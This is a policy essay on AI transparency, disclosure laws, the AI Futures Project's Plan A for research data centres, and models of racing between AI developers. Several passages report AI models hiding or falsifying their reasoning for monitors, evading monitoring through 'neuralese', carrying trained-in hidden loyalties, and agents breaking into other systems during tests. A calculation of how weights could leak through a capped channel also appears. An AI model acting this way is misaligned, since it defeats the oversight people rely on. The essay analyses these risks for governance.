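Companies make many disclosures when they release a model, but they can use a model for research long before then, or never release it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

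OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. If companies kept their best models internal, the public could not test them and would have to judge them by whatever the companies chose to show. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which revealed much about the model's mathematical ability but little about its ability to make weapons or evade monitoring.

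Mills also reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. METR's report found that the leading models of early 2026 needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which made monitoring likely to work. If the sources are right, part of METR's reassurance was out of date within months. METR favours assessing each company periodically instead of only testing a model when it goes on sale, and unreleased models strengthen the case for this.

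China's rules on generative AI leave a similar gap. Bello notes that an early draft in 2023 covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. Bello also cites a September 2026 paper in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others warn that systems that automate AI research will first be used inside companies, where outsiders may not see them.

### What the law requires, and of whom

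Most disclosure laws for advanced AI apply only above a threshold of compute, revenue or spending. These thresholds spare ordinary developers the paperwork, but they also exempt most small actors.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Does it cover a small actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Reports on new models and serious safety incidents; the largest also report on risks from internal use | Only above 10²⁶ operations |
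| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Safety plans, and serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers who put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; above the line, also risks and serious incidents | Yes, if it puts such a model on the EU market |
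| California's SB 27 (a bill) | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Capabilities, staff surveys and compute use | No |

A group with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about eight years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but less than ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. So a well-funded small company could fall under the EU's stricter rules. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model usually wouldn't, because under the European Commission's guidelines they take on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The EU AI Act's rules for developers also don't cover someone who builds a model in secret and puts nothing on the market.

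President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" to cover everything that the term "artificial intelligence" covers, with no threshold. Bello objects that a term for every AI system can't mark the point at which a more capable one needs closer monitoring. The definition covers small actors' models as well as large companies', but it doesn't by itself require anyone to report anything. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but someone building AI in secret would have no reason to sign.

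SB 27, introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would give the public more information about large companies and limit the share of compute they spend on frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but criticise its enforcement. Independent checks of the companies' reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research compute takes effect, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit them. Startups could also use the largest companies' models for AI research without the work counting towards those companies' limits.

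Lifland and colleagues also expect companies to avoid some of the bill's rules by doing research with models trained on fewer than 10²⁵ operations. They think methods have probably improved enough for a new model below that threshold to outperform older, larger ones. Small actors would benefit from the same improvements, so more of them could develop models with a given capability without reaching the threshold.

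A group that rents its chips could also split a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies could probably detect this from what they can already observe about their customers' work. That would help expose a small group without requiring it to report itself, but only if the company renting it the chips checked for split training runs.

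## What would it mean to make nearly all frontier AI research public?

Most current disclosure laws and audits let companies keep their training methods secret. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends making those methods public. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which they delay until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends such a deal without presenting it as the most likely future, but it does predict what would follow from one.

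Total research transparency would cover the algorithms, code and documentation of every frontier project. The model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, slightly overstated it when he told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations would also stay private, as he explained in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

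Large developers would have to publish their research. A small group working on its own could read all of it while publishing nothing itself. The group would learn how to train a frontier model, but everyone else would also learn from the research how much such a group could do if it got enough chips.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness would do harm by causing an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He explains in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) why he changed his mind. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

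Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear that the public would object, rivals would speed up and they would be ordered to stop. Meanwhile, they would use the AI to automate their research. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The company would have reason to involve the president early, because a president who had already approved the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

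He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI with goals its makers hadn't intended, and that the makers wouldn't realize this. If they did get its goals right, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

The fear of a race no longer persuaded him, because he had concluded that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project, just as Soviet spies had found out about the Manhattan Project while it stayed hidden from Congress. This is a good argument about states with intelligence services, but a lone builder has no spies, so secrecy might keep a method from that person for years even if the Chinese government learned it.

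Kokotajlo's proposals in 2025 were also milder than Plan A. Companies would publish the test scores of their best internal models, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, and maintain a public *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the system doesn't endanger people. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission. He argued that such disclosures would mostly give China information that it already had or that wouldn't speed up its progress.

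Plan A would also make training methods public. Because these would help a rival go faster, that defence no longer covers everything. Plan A relies instead on the treaty, arguing that a covert project could do much less with what it read if the two governments slowed the discovery of new methods and tracked nearly all AI chips.

### Inside the data centres

Plan A divides AI hardware between two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Anyone can send a request, but only verified output from those models may come out. Research data centres run the experiments and training. They pose a much greater risk, because an intelligence explosion could start there. Tech companies still own them, and several companies share each campus. US and Chinese auditors make sure each company logs its activities.

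Some inference is too risky to treat as ordinary customer work. AIs that do AI research must run on the research campus. AIs that help build robots or chips, or that do research relevant to engineered pandemics, can run in the inference data centres, but the operators must record what these AIs do. Guards then drive the records to the research campus, where safety researchers study them. Ordinary uses, such as chatbots and legal or medical work, can go entirely unrecorded only if the model is behind the frontier.

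The research campus sorts its information into three databases.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, and some datasets and training settings | No human |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning | People working on the campus |
| Transparent public | A record of all information that enters or leaves, including the public's queries and the answers | Everyone |

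As Cotra points out, not even the researchers who train a model can see its weights, but they and anyone else who pays can experiment on it. A member of the public could rent compute on the campus, fine-tune a half-trained model, watch its errors fall during training or ask an AI to analyse the logs. A small group with enough money could therefore study frontier models this way, as long as it accepted that others could see its work. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous AI would have more reason to read the public database and do the work elsewhere.

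### Could the weights leak out?

Data could leave the campus for the public database at no more than about 1 megabyte a second. Users would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and everything they sent out would also appear in a free public copy. One megabyte is roughly two novels of plain text, so papers and code could come out almost at once. Model weights take far longer:

time = size of the model ÷ (speed of the channel × share of the channel used).

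A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. At the full speed of one megabyte per second, it would leak in a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

| Share of the channel used | 1-terabyte model | 10-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 10% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 0.1% | 32 years | 317 years |

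Astral Codex Ten says that leaking the weights over the network would take decades. For a 1-terabyte model, that is true only if the thief can use only about a thousandth of the channel's capacity. At full capacity, the model would have to be about 315 terabytes for the leak to take even one decade.

The cap therefore can't protect the weights by itself. A thief who used the whole channel for 11 days would have to outbid everyone else, and other users would notice. A slower leak hidden in ordinary-looking reports is harder to rule out, and the paper raises this danger when it discusses a stricter version of the plan. Because all outgoing data becomes public, outsiders could search it for hidden weights. But if they missed the weights, the stolen model would already be on the open internet, where a small actor who knew how to decode it could download it.

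So security depends mostly on the other safeguards. People with access to the opaque database must not be able to send data out, and somebody has to check what leaves. According to Astral Codex Ten, guards would search people for USB drives, which is sensible because a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. Finished models also have to go to the inference data centres over a much faster connection, and each of those sites then has a copy to protect.

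The same cap limits what the public can see. If a token averages four characters, 5,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each would alone fill the channel. Outsiders would get the logs that somebody had paid to send out, plus summaries from AIs inside the campus, and would have to trust those AIs not to omit anything important.

### Three alternatives to full publication

The authors compare total research transparency with three other arrangements.

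| Option | What happens to new methods | New training runs? | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone can read nearly all of them | Yes | Nearly everything except weights and some data |
| Filtered transparency | They stay in a secure area, apart from what researchers remember when they leave | Yes | Reports approved by both governments, perhaps with redactions |
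| Algorithmic security | They stay in the secure area, and so do the researchers | Yes | Almost nothing |
| A halt to large-scale research | Large experiments stop producing them | No | There are no new models to assess |

Filtered transparency covers a range of policies, from nearly full publication with few redactions to something close to algorithmic security with many. It protects methods less well than one might expect, because researchers can memorise an algorithm and take it home. The authors guess, very roughly, that nearly half of all progress in methods would leak anyway, compared with two thirds under full publication.

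Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications, so the outside world has to trust the auditors completely. A member of the team imagines that the auditors might send out only a periodic yes-or-no signal. The same person estimates that outsiders would get about 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions under full publication, 40% under filtered transparency and essentially none under algorithmic security. These are personal judgements, and the AI Futures Project wrote the day after the launch that it still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

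A halt would resemble the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and inspectors would need to check only declared hardware, not anyone's algorithms. Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a halt of about six months in 2029. But *AI 2040* favors continuing with slow, supervised research, partly on the grounds that a long halt might collapse before anyone had made AI safe. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo agreed that a halt might be even better than Plan A.

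A critic in the same discussion wanted to let only researchers with security clearance learn about advanced methods, and to make passing them on a serious crime. The United States has long treated sensitive military research on radar this way. Kokotajlo replied that this would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, and that restricting speech is generally bad, though he was open to it if the political will appeared and someone could reduce the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of a very efficient method that the public didn't know, and each could run it without the other finding out. The critic replied that even then he expected human extinction within three years, with 95% probability, but he hoped the restrictions would delay such a discovery.

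The authors say that choosing among the options that allow new training depends mainly on whether poor regulation or covert projects are the greater danger. They worry more about poor regulation, so they favour publication. Someone who worries mainly about lone builders could accept all their estimates and still prefer a more secretive option.

### What publication is supposed to achieve

A government that wants to regulate an AI company today has to rely heavily on that company's own experts, who have an obvious conflict of interest. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since they would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but they might all oppose industry-wide rules. Publishing the research would let academics, courts and anyone else examine a company's safety case, and would let many more safety researchers work on the latest models.

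Cotra expects publication to remove the restrictions METR faced when it assessed four AI companies, and to make rules easier to enforce. Informed outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could object as soon as a company violated the spirit of a rule, so regulators would not have to foresee every loophole.

The authors also expect publication to weaken the race for better methods. Their example is "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers think readable reasoning makes AI safer because people can monitor it, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case its competitors do. The companies METR assessed deny using it, but outsiders can't easily check.

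Suppose a company started a neuralese project under total research transparency. Its rivals would soon notice, because the code and experiments would be public. The US and Chinese governments could discuss whether to ban the method. If they allowed it, every other company could copy it, so the first company would have made its model harder to monitor without gaining a lasting lead. Under filtered transparency, the company might keep its lead, and would have a motive to persuade regulators that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

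This argument is plausible for companies that compete for customers, but it has gaps. One reader of the scenario objected that being first is valuable even if others soon copy the method. The authors acknowledge that some improvements spread slowly because they depend on huge libraries of training tasks or on software designed for particular hardware. They also expect many researchers to want more capable models regardless of profit. The argument doesn't apply to a small group that wants a superintelligence for its own purposes and doesn't care about selling it.

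Publication would also make it harder to cheat on the campus. A company that disguised a forbidden training run might fool a few overworked auditors, but it couldn't know what analyses thousands of outsiders would try. Publication wouldn't expose a model trained on hidden chips elsewhere, because the public database would contain no record of it.

A related danger is a hidden loyalty, where a developer secretly trains an AI to put the developer's interests above those of its users or the public. According to the proposal, a published record of every training step would basically eliminate this threat. This is doubtful because some of the training data would be in the opaque database, and a company could try to put the examples that train the loyalty there. Monitors would need a way to check data that no human may read.

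Another reader gave an example of how hard such things might be to notice. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics feel the model has also become more intelligent, but the usual benchmarks don't show it and the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work. They write to the American regulator, which is also dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and a floating data centre's effect on fish. Under Plan A the academics could examine the training code and run their own tests. But they might not be able to see the dataset, and they would still have to persuade an overloaded regulator to act.

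Finally, publishing the research is meant to help other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls the most powerful AI. Kokotajlo compares the result to food with an ingredients label, because many similar AI products would compete and buyers would know what went into them.

### Costs the authors accept

According to the plan, the main drawback of publication is that methods spread to covert projects. This is one reason the plan relies on compute for most of its progress.

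They also warn that requiring companies to publish everything could lead to safety theatre, with companies avoiding research that might make them look bad, such as tests of how often their models misbehave. In a filtered system, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the embarrassing results. Requiring publication might therefore reduce the evidence available to share, unless outsiders ran the tests themselves, as Plan A would allow.

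Companies might also spend less on safety research if competitors could use the results for free. A member of the team suggests large subsidies, or temporarily letting a company that invents a safety technique deploy more capable models than its rivals. This would restore a commercial reward for good safety work, but regulators would have to decide which techniques made models safer.

One reader pointed out that openness is hard to reverse. A government can publish a secret later, but it can't make people forget a published method. If nobody is sure which policy is best, that is a reason to try more limited disclosure first.

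### Why companies and governments would resist

Leading AI companies would lose much of what makes them valuable. The authors see better algorithms as the companies' main protection against competitors, and Cotra writes that the plan would mean strong-arming some of the world's most powerful firms into wiping out this intellectual property. The companies might also have a legal claim to compensation. One variant would require them to publish their methods as detailed patents, so that everyone could read the methods but competitors could not use them for some time. This would preserve more of the companies' profits, though patent law would hardly deter someone building AI covertly.

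Companies support milder measures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for common rules on transparency and accountability, government tests before release, and support for independent assessments. It also calls for stronger security, after OpenAI's own agents broke into other systems during tests.

Cotra thinks publication would also give up a large part of the American lead over China, and the authors expect much of the executive branch to oppose it for that reason. There is also a strong push in Washington for tighter security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies. Guarding model weights would fit both this view and Plan A, but an official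 who regards algorithms as national secrets would be unlikely to agree to publish them.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doubted that the companies would stay private long enough to publish anything. The reader argued that a government would probably take them over if it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, and would have no reason to make the deal with China if it didn't. The United States already has legal powers it could use for a takeover, and taking over unpopular companies might win votes.

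Rodriguez and Cox report that the team behind Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Timewell, a Japanese company that has summarised the project's documents, gives the team's range as 3–15%. Even if Plan A went ahead, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Since the launch, the group has turned to what the United States could do alone. It published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, according to Timewell, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. But if that is true, publishing American methods before China had agreed to anything would help Chinese developers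 catch up. The United States could limit its companies' research alone, but it would have good reason to wait for a deal before publishing that research.

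## Would openness help the small actor or speed up the race?

Anyone who can read a published method can use it, and a government that makes companies publish their research can't choose the readers. Transparency might therefore spread the abilities it is meant to keep from dangerous actors. It might also make large developers more reckless, if each could see a rival close behind.

### What a watcher learns and what a builder learns

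A company or government could disclose where AI chips are, that a capability exists, how someone achieved it, or the model weights. Some of these disclosures would help someone build a dangerous AI much more than others.

| Information | Use to a watcher | Use to a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Shows where to inspect and which chips are missing | Very little |
| That a capability exists | Gives time to prepare rules and defences | Shows that the goal is achievable |
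| How someone achieved it | Lets outsiders check safety claims and judge what others could build | Saves many failed experiments |
| The weights | Allow tests without the developer's permission | Provide the finished product |

A list of chip locations helps people who monitor AI development far more than people who build AI, because reading it wouldn't make anyone better at training a model. According to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A thief could still use the list to choose a target, and a rival government could use it to estimate its competitor's strength.

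News that a capability exists gives defenders time to prepare, but it can also start a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. A small actor would learn from such news that a goal is worth funding, but would still have to work out how to reach it.

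Methods are the hard case because they are useful to both sides. A friend of Cotra's compared METR's questionnaire for AI companies to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Publishing methods would be like publishing the blueprints, which burglars could also read. Biology has a similar problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that officials paid more attention to the spread of biological weapons after gene sequences for Ebola and influenza appeared online.

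Model weights help the builder most, because a builder with a copy doesn't have to train a model. Watchers can learn much of what they need by paying to use the model while the weights stay private. This is why Plan A would publish methods but not weights.

### The openness Bostrom favours and the openness he fears

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes between kinds of openness, since a developer can be open about its safety techniques and secretive about its code. He thinks openness about safety techniques is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, because it would favour projects whose aims many people share and might persuade rivals that they would gain something even if they lost the race.

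He is less sure about disclosing capabilities. If developers revealed what their models could do, society could plan ahead, and a government would know when it had to take control of a leading project. But disclosure might also intensify the race.

Bostrom fears openness about scientific methods and source code in the last stages before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can wait and still finish first. Without that lead, waiting lets someone else go first, and in a large enough group of competitors at least one will probably go ahead without the mechanism. The same applies to a precaution that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

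Openness might also leave less time to make AI safe. Researchers already share much of their safety work, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outside researchers could work on the latest systems, and they might help more with safety than with capability, because tests are less likely to reveal a developer's mistaken confidence about safety. Openness would also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom still judges the political effects of closer competition to be negative on balance for someone who mainly wants to avoid human extinction and similar catastrophes. Someone who gives priority to people alive today might accept more risk for faster progress.

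The risk of publishing also depends on how far off superintelligence is. If it is far off, methods published now will have spread anyway before the critical stage, so publishing them does little harm. In 2017 this was a reason not to worry much about ordinary AI papers. It is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the leading companies' research. Bostrom suggests that a project could start open and close later, but points out that others couldn't then rely on it to share the benefits.

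### A small group with everyone else's research

Bostrom also considers whether openness would help a "guy in a garage". In his view, sharing algorithms favours whoever already has the most chips if compute is the main limit, but openness favours small groups if hardware is plentiful and only one discovery is missing.

In a completely closed world, each team would have to make every discovery itself, so a team ten times larger would be more than ten times as likely to finish first. If everyone shared their work, a team would need to add only the last idea, so its chance of finishing first might be roughly proportional to its size.

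Suppose one large company employs 1,000 researchers and there are 100 independent groups of ten. The groups together have as many researchers as the company, so with shared research they have a 50% chance of making the last discovery. If, without sharing, a team's chance rises with the square of its size, the company has a weight of 1,000,000 and the groups have a combined weight of 10,000, which gives them about a 1% chance. The square is only an example, but it shows how openness could change the odds without giving anyone more chips.

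The answer depends partly on whether a small group could overtake the largest developers, which Byrnes and the AI Futures Project disagree about. If progress depends on large experiments, publishing research gives small groups methods they can't afford to use. If Byrnes is right that one discovery could make superintelligence cheap, publishing might give them everything else they need, and would spread the discovery too once someone made it.

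### How much would leak anyway?

Keeping research secret is also difficult, so the effect of publishing it depends on how much would have leaked anyway. The AI Futures Project has very roughly estimated what share of progress in methods would leak under the arrangements it considered. The last column shows how much a covert project would save through leaks if the declared projects became 100 times more efficient and it discovered nothing itself. The calculation treats each percentage as a share of the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so a 67% leak gives a saving of 100^0.67, or about 22-fold.

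| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Covert project's saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2-fold |

The estimates depend on what kind of progress the team expects. People can easily describe or memorise a new model design or a better way to adjust weights during training, but a huge dataset is much harder to pass on. Even under full publication, some of the gains would not spread because they depend on data or other details that remain secret. The team says it has no security experts and would like some to make their own forecasts, including how long the leaks would take.

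On these figures, publishing everything gives a covert project about 2.5 times the saving it would have under filtered transparency. That difference is modest for a government but could be much larger for a small actor. Under filtered transparency, methods leak mainly through researchers' memories, and mostly to their own governments, so a lone builder might hear little of them. If none reached small groups, publication would give them the whole 22-fold saving, and a training run that would have needed 220 chips would need ten.

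The AI Futures Project accepts the leakage partly because it considers it unrealistic to protect algorithms from the most capable state spies. Under its plan, there would be fewer new algorithms to protect, and regulators would steer companies towards the kinds of improvement that spread slowly. The plan also relies on the gap in compute. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while declared projects use about 100 million for research, so a method that is 2.5 times better would do little to close the 200-fold gap.

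That is a good answer for a government worried about another government overtaking it. That answer matters less if a dangerous AI needs a fixed amount of compute, because a small group would then not have to catch up with anyone, and every published improvement would reduce the number of chips the group needed.

### Critics who would restrict research itself

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, the critic who wanted security clearances for advanced research argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their discoveries freely. He said that the transformer, which Google published, made the success of OpenAI and Anthropic possible. If sharing drives progress, stopping it would slow everyone down. He would also ban new AI laboratories and stop existing ones from raising money.

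If it worked, this would protect against small actors better than Plan A. But he admitted that if the United States merely kept its research from foreigners, other governments would invest more in their own. He therefore wanted Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Even then, the rules could restrain only researchers the authorities knew about.

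Another participant argued that total research transparency assumes nobody can use new techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. If that is wrong, keeping new weights secret won't be enough, because any individual could download an old model and apply the latest published method to it. The cheap fine-tuning that turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B into s1-32B was a mild version of this. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go, but publishing the methods would let many more people attempt them.

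In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project suggests a version of the plan that limits compute more and algorithms less. This version would be easier to enforce and would leave fewer idle chips for a government to seize if the treaty collapsed. It would probably be worse for the small-actor problem, though, because published methods would keep improving, and small groups need better methods more than operators of giant data centres do.

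### A model of the race

Openness could also make the large developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

Several teams are racing to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

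A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it.
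- It can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worth about s − Δ, its own chance of success.

The team behind will let the leader win as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, because a winner's expected value is simply s. It therefore chooses

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

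For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth nearly 0.3 to that team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, so it would race. If the gap were only 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would be 75%.

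### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the private setting, each team knows only its own, and in the public setting, everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
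|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A larger μ means that skill matters more, because cutting corners can never add more than 1 to a team's score.

In the private setting, a team takes big risks only if its own capability is low. The more capable team wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. In the public setting, even two highly capable teams take big risks if their capabilities are close. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², but the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ. This is why public information is worse in three of the four rows.

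Public information is safer when skill and enmity are both low, as in the third row. Both teams are then often weak, and with private information they would take risks even when they were far apart. Public information lets them see the gap and take fewer risks.

The no-information setting is the safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now measure their models constantly, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

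Having more competitors usually makes disaster more likely. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% in the public setting, and from 33% to 67% in the private one. Publishing methods could therefore also add to the danger if it brought more developers close to the front.

### When a small lead isn't enough to win

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that rule with a probability. If a team's score is higher by d, its chance of winning against one rival is

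1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

The result depends on m, which measures how decisive the race is. When m is high, seeing that a rival is close is dangerous because even a small sacrifice of safety may decide the race. Cutting corners gains little when m is low, even against a close rival, so the benefit of discovering large gaps matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer above about m = 6.

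Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with historical cases, including the Cold War missile race, which they blame on private information. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, mostly after learning the truth, so ignorance can't explain the whole build-up. The two countries were also largely racing to build more of an existing weapon, whereas the model concerns races for a new one.

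The atomic bomb fits the argument better. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Sputnik fits the opposite prediction, since a public success by a close rival made the United States hurry. Both effects are therefore possible, but we can't infer the value of m for AI from these cases. It would be very high if a developer a few weeks ahead could start an intelligence explosion that nobody else could catch up with, and much lower if rivals could copy each advance and recover.

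### Does publication remove the prize?

Supporters of total research transparency reply that it would give companies less reason to look for dangerous methods, because competitors could copy them immediately. Bostrom makes the related point that developers who expect to share in the benefits, whoever wins, have less reason to put speed before safety.

In the two-team model, publishing methods would make losing less painful, so enmity (e) would fall. But it would also shrink the gap between the teams (Δ), because part of the leader's advantage comes from knowing something the others don't. Since the leader's safety is Δ/e, publishing makes the leader safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the gap.

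In the earlier example, the gap was 0.4 and the enmity 0.8. If secret methods account for 0.3 of that gap and compute for the rest, publishing the methods would cut the gap to 0.1. Enmity would then have to fall below 0.2 for the leader to be safer than before. If enmity stayed at 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 87.5%. The race models don't include this effect because in them information only reveals the gap and doesn't change it.

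Publishing new methods also may not remove the incentive to find them. Bostrom lists several rewards that would remain. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a brief monopoly. Researchers like to publish because it shows employers their skill. A firm can also profit from a public idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company whose new technique opens up its own ore deposits. An AI company with the largest data centres is in a similar position, since a better algorithm makes its chips more productive even if everyone knows it.

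According to a participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the AI Futures Project has accepted much of this criticism. On a podcast, he agreed that the "load-bearing part" of slowing down new methods has to come from regulation. Transparency would then mainly help governments enforce the rules.

Other models lend some support to sharing more selectively. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader gives the laggard some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A leader that had already published everything would have less to offer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology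 unless it catches up with the leader. Publishing methods could help it catch up.

### Watching precautions as well as capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* varies whether teams know each other's capabilities, but teams can't make a binding agreement about safety in any of its three settings. A treaty is supposed to change that. If both teams in the example with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 agreed to take full precautions, the leader would still win and there would be no disaster. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the other team's from 0.1 to 0.2.

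But if the leader kept its promise, the other team could cheat by choosing a safety level just under 0.6. It would win, with an expected value of nearly 0.6. So both sides need to be able to see each other's precautions and stop anyone who abandons them. This is the strongest argument for letting auditors into research data centres, and it holds even in a very decisive race. The methods needn't be published, though, because auditors could report violations without revealing the research.

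The danger is that such a deal might collapse after the methods are public. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario pointed out that dozens of laboratories might then be able to build a superintelligence, instead of one or two. In the model, this would mean more teams with smaller gaps between them, and no treaty to require them to be careful. Publication is therefore much safer if governments can rely on the treaty to last.

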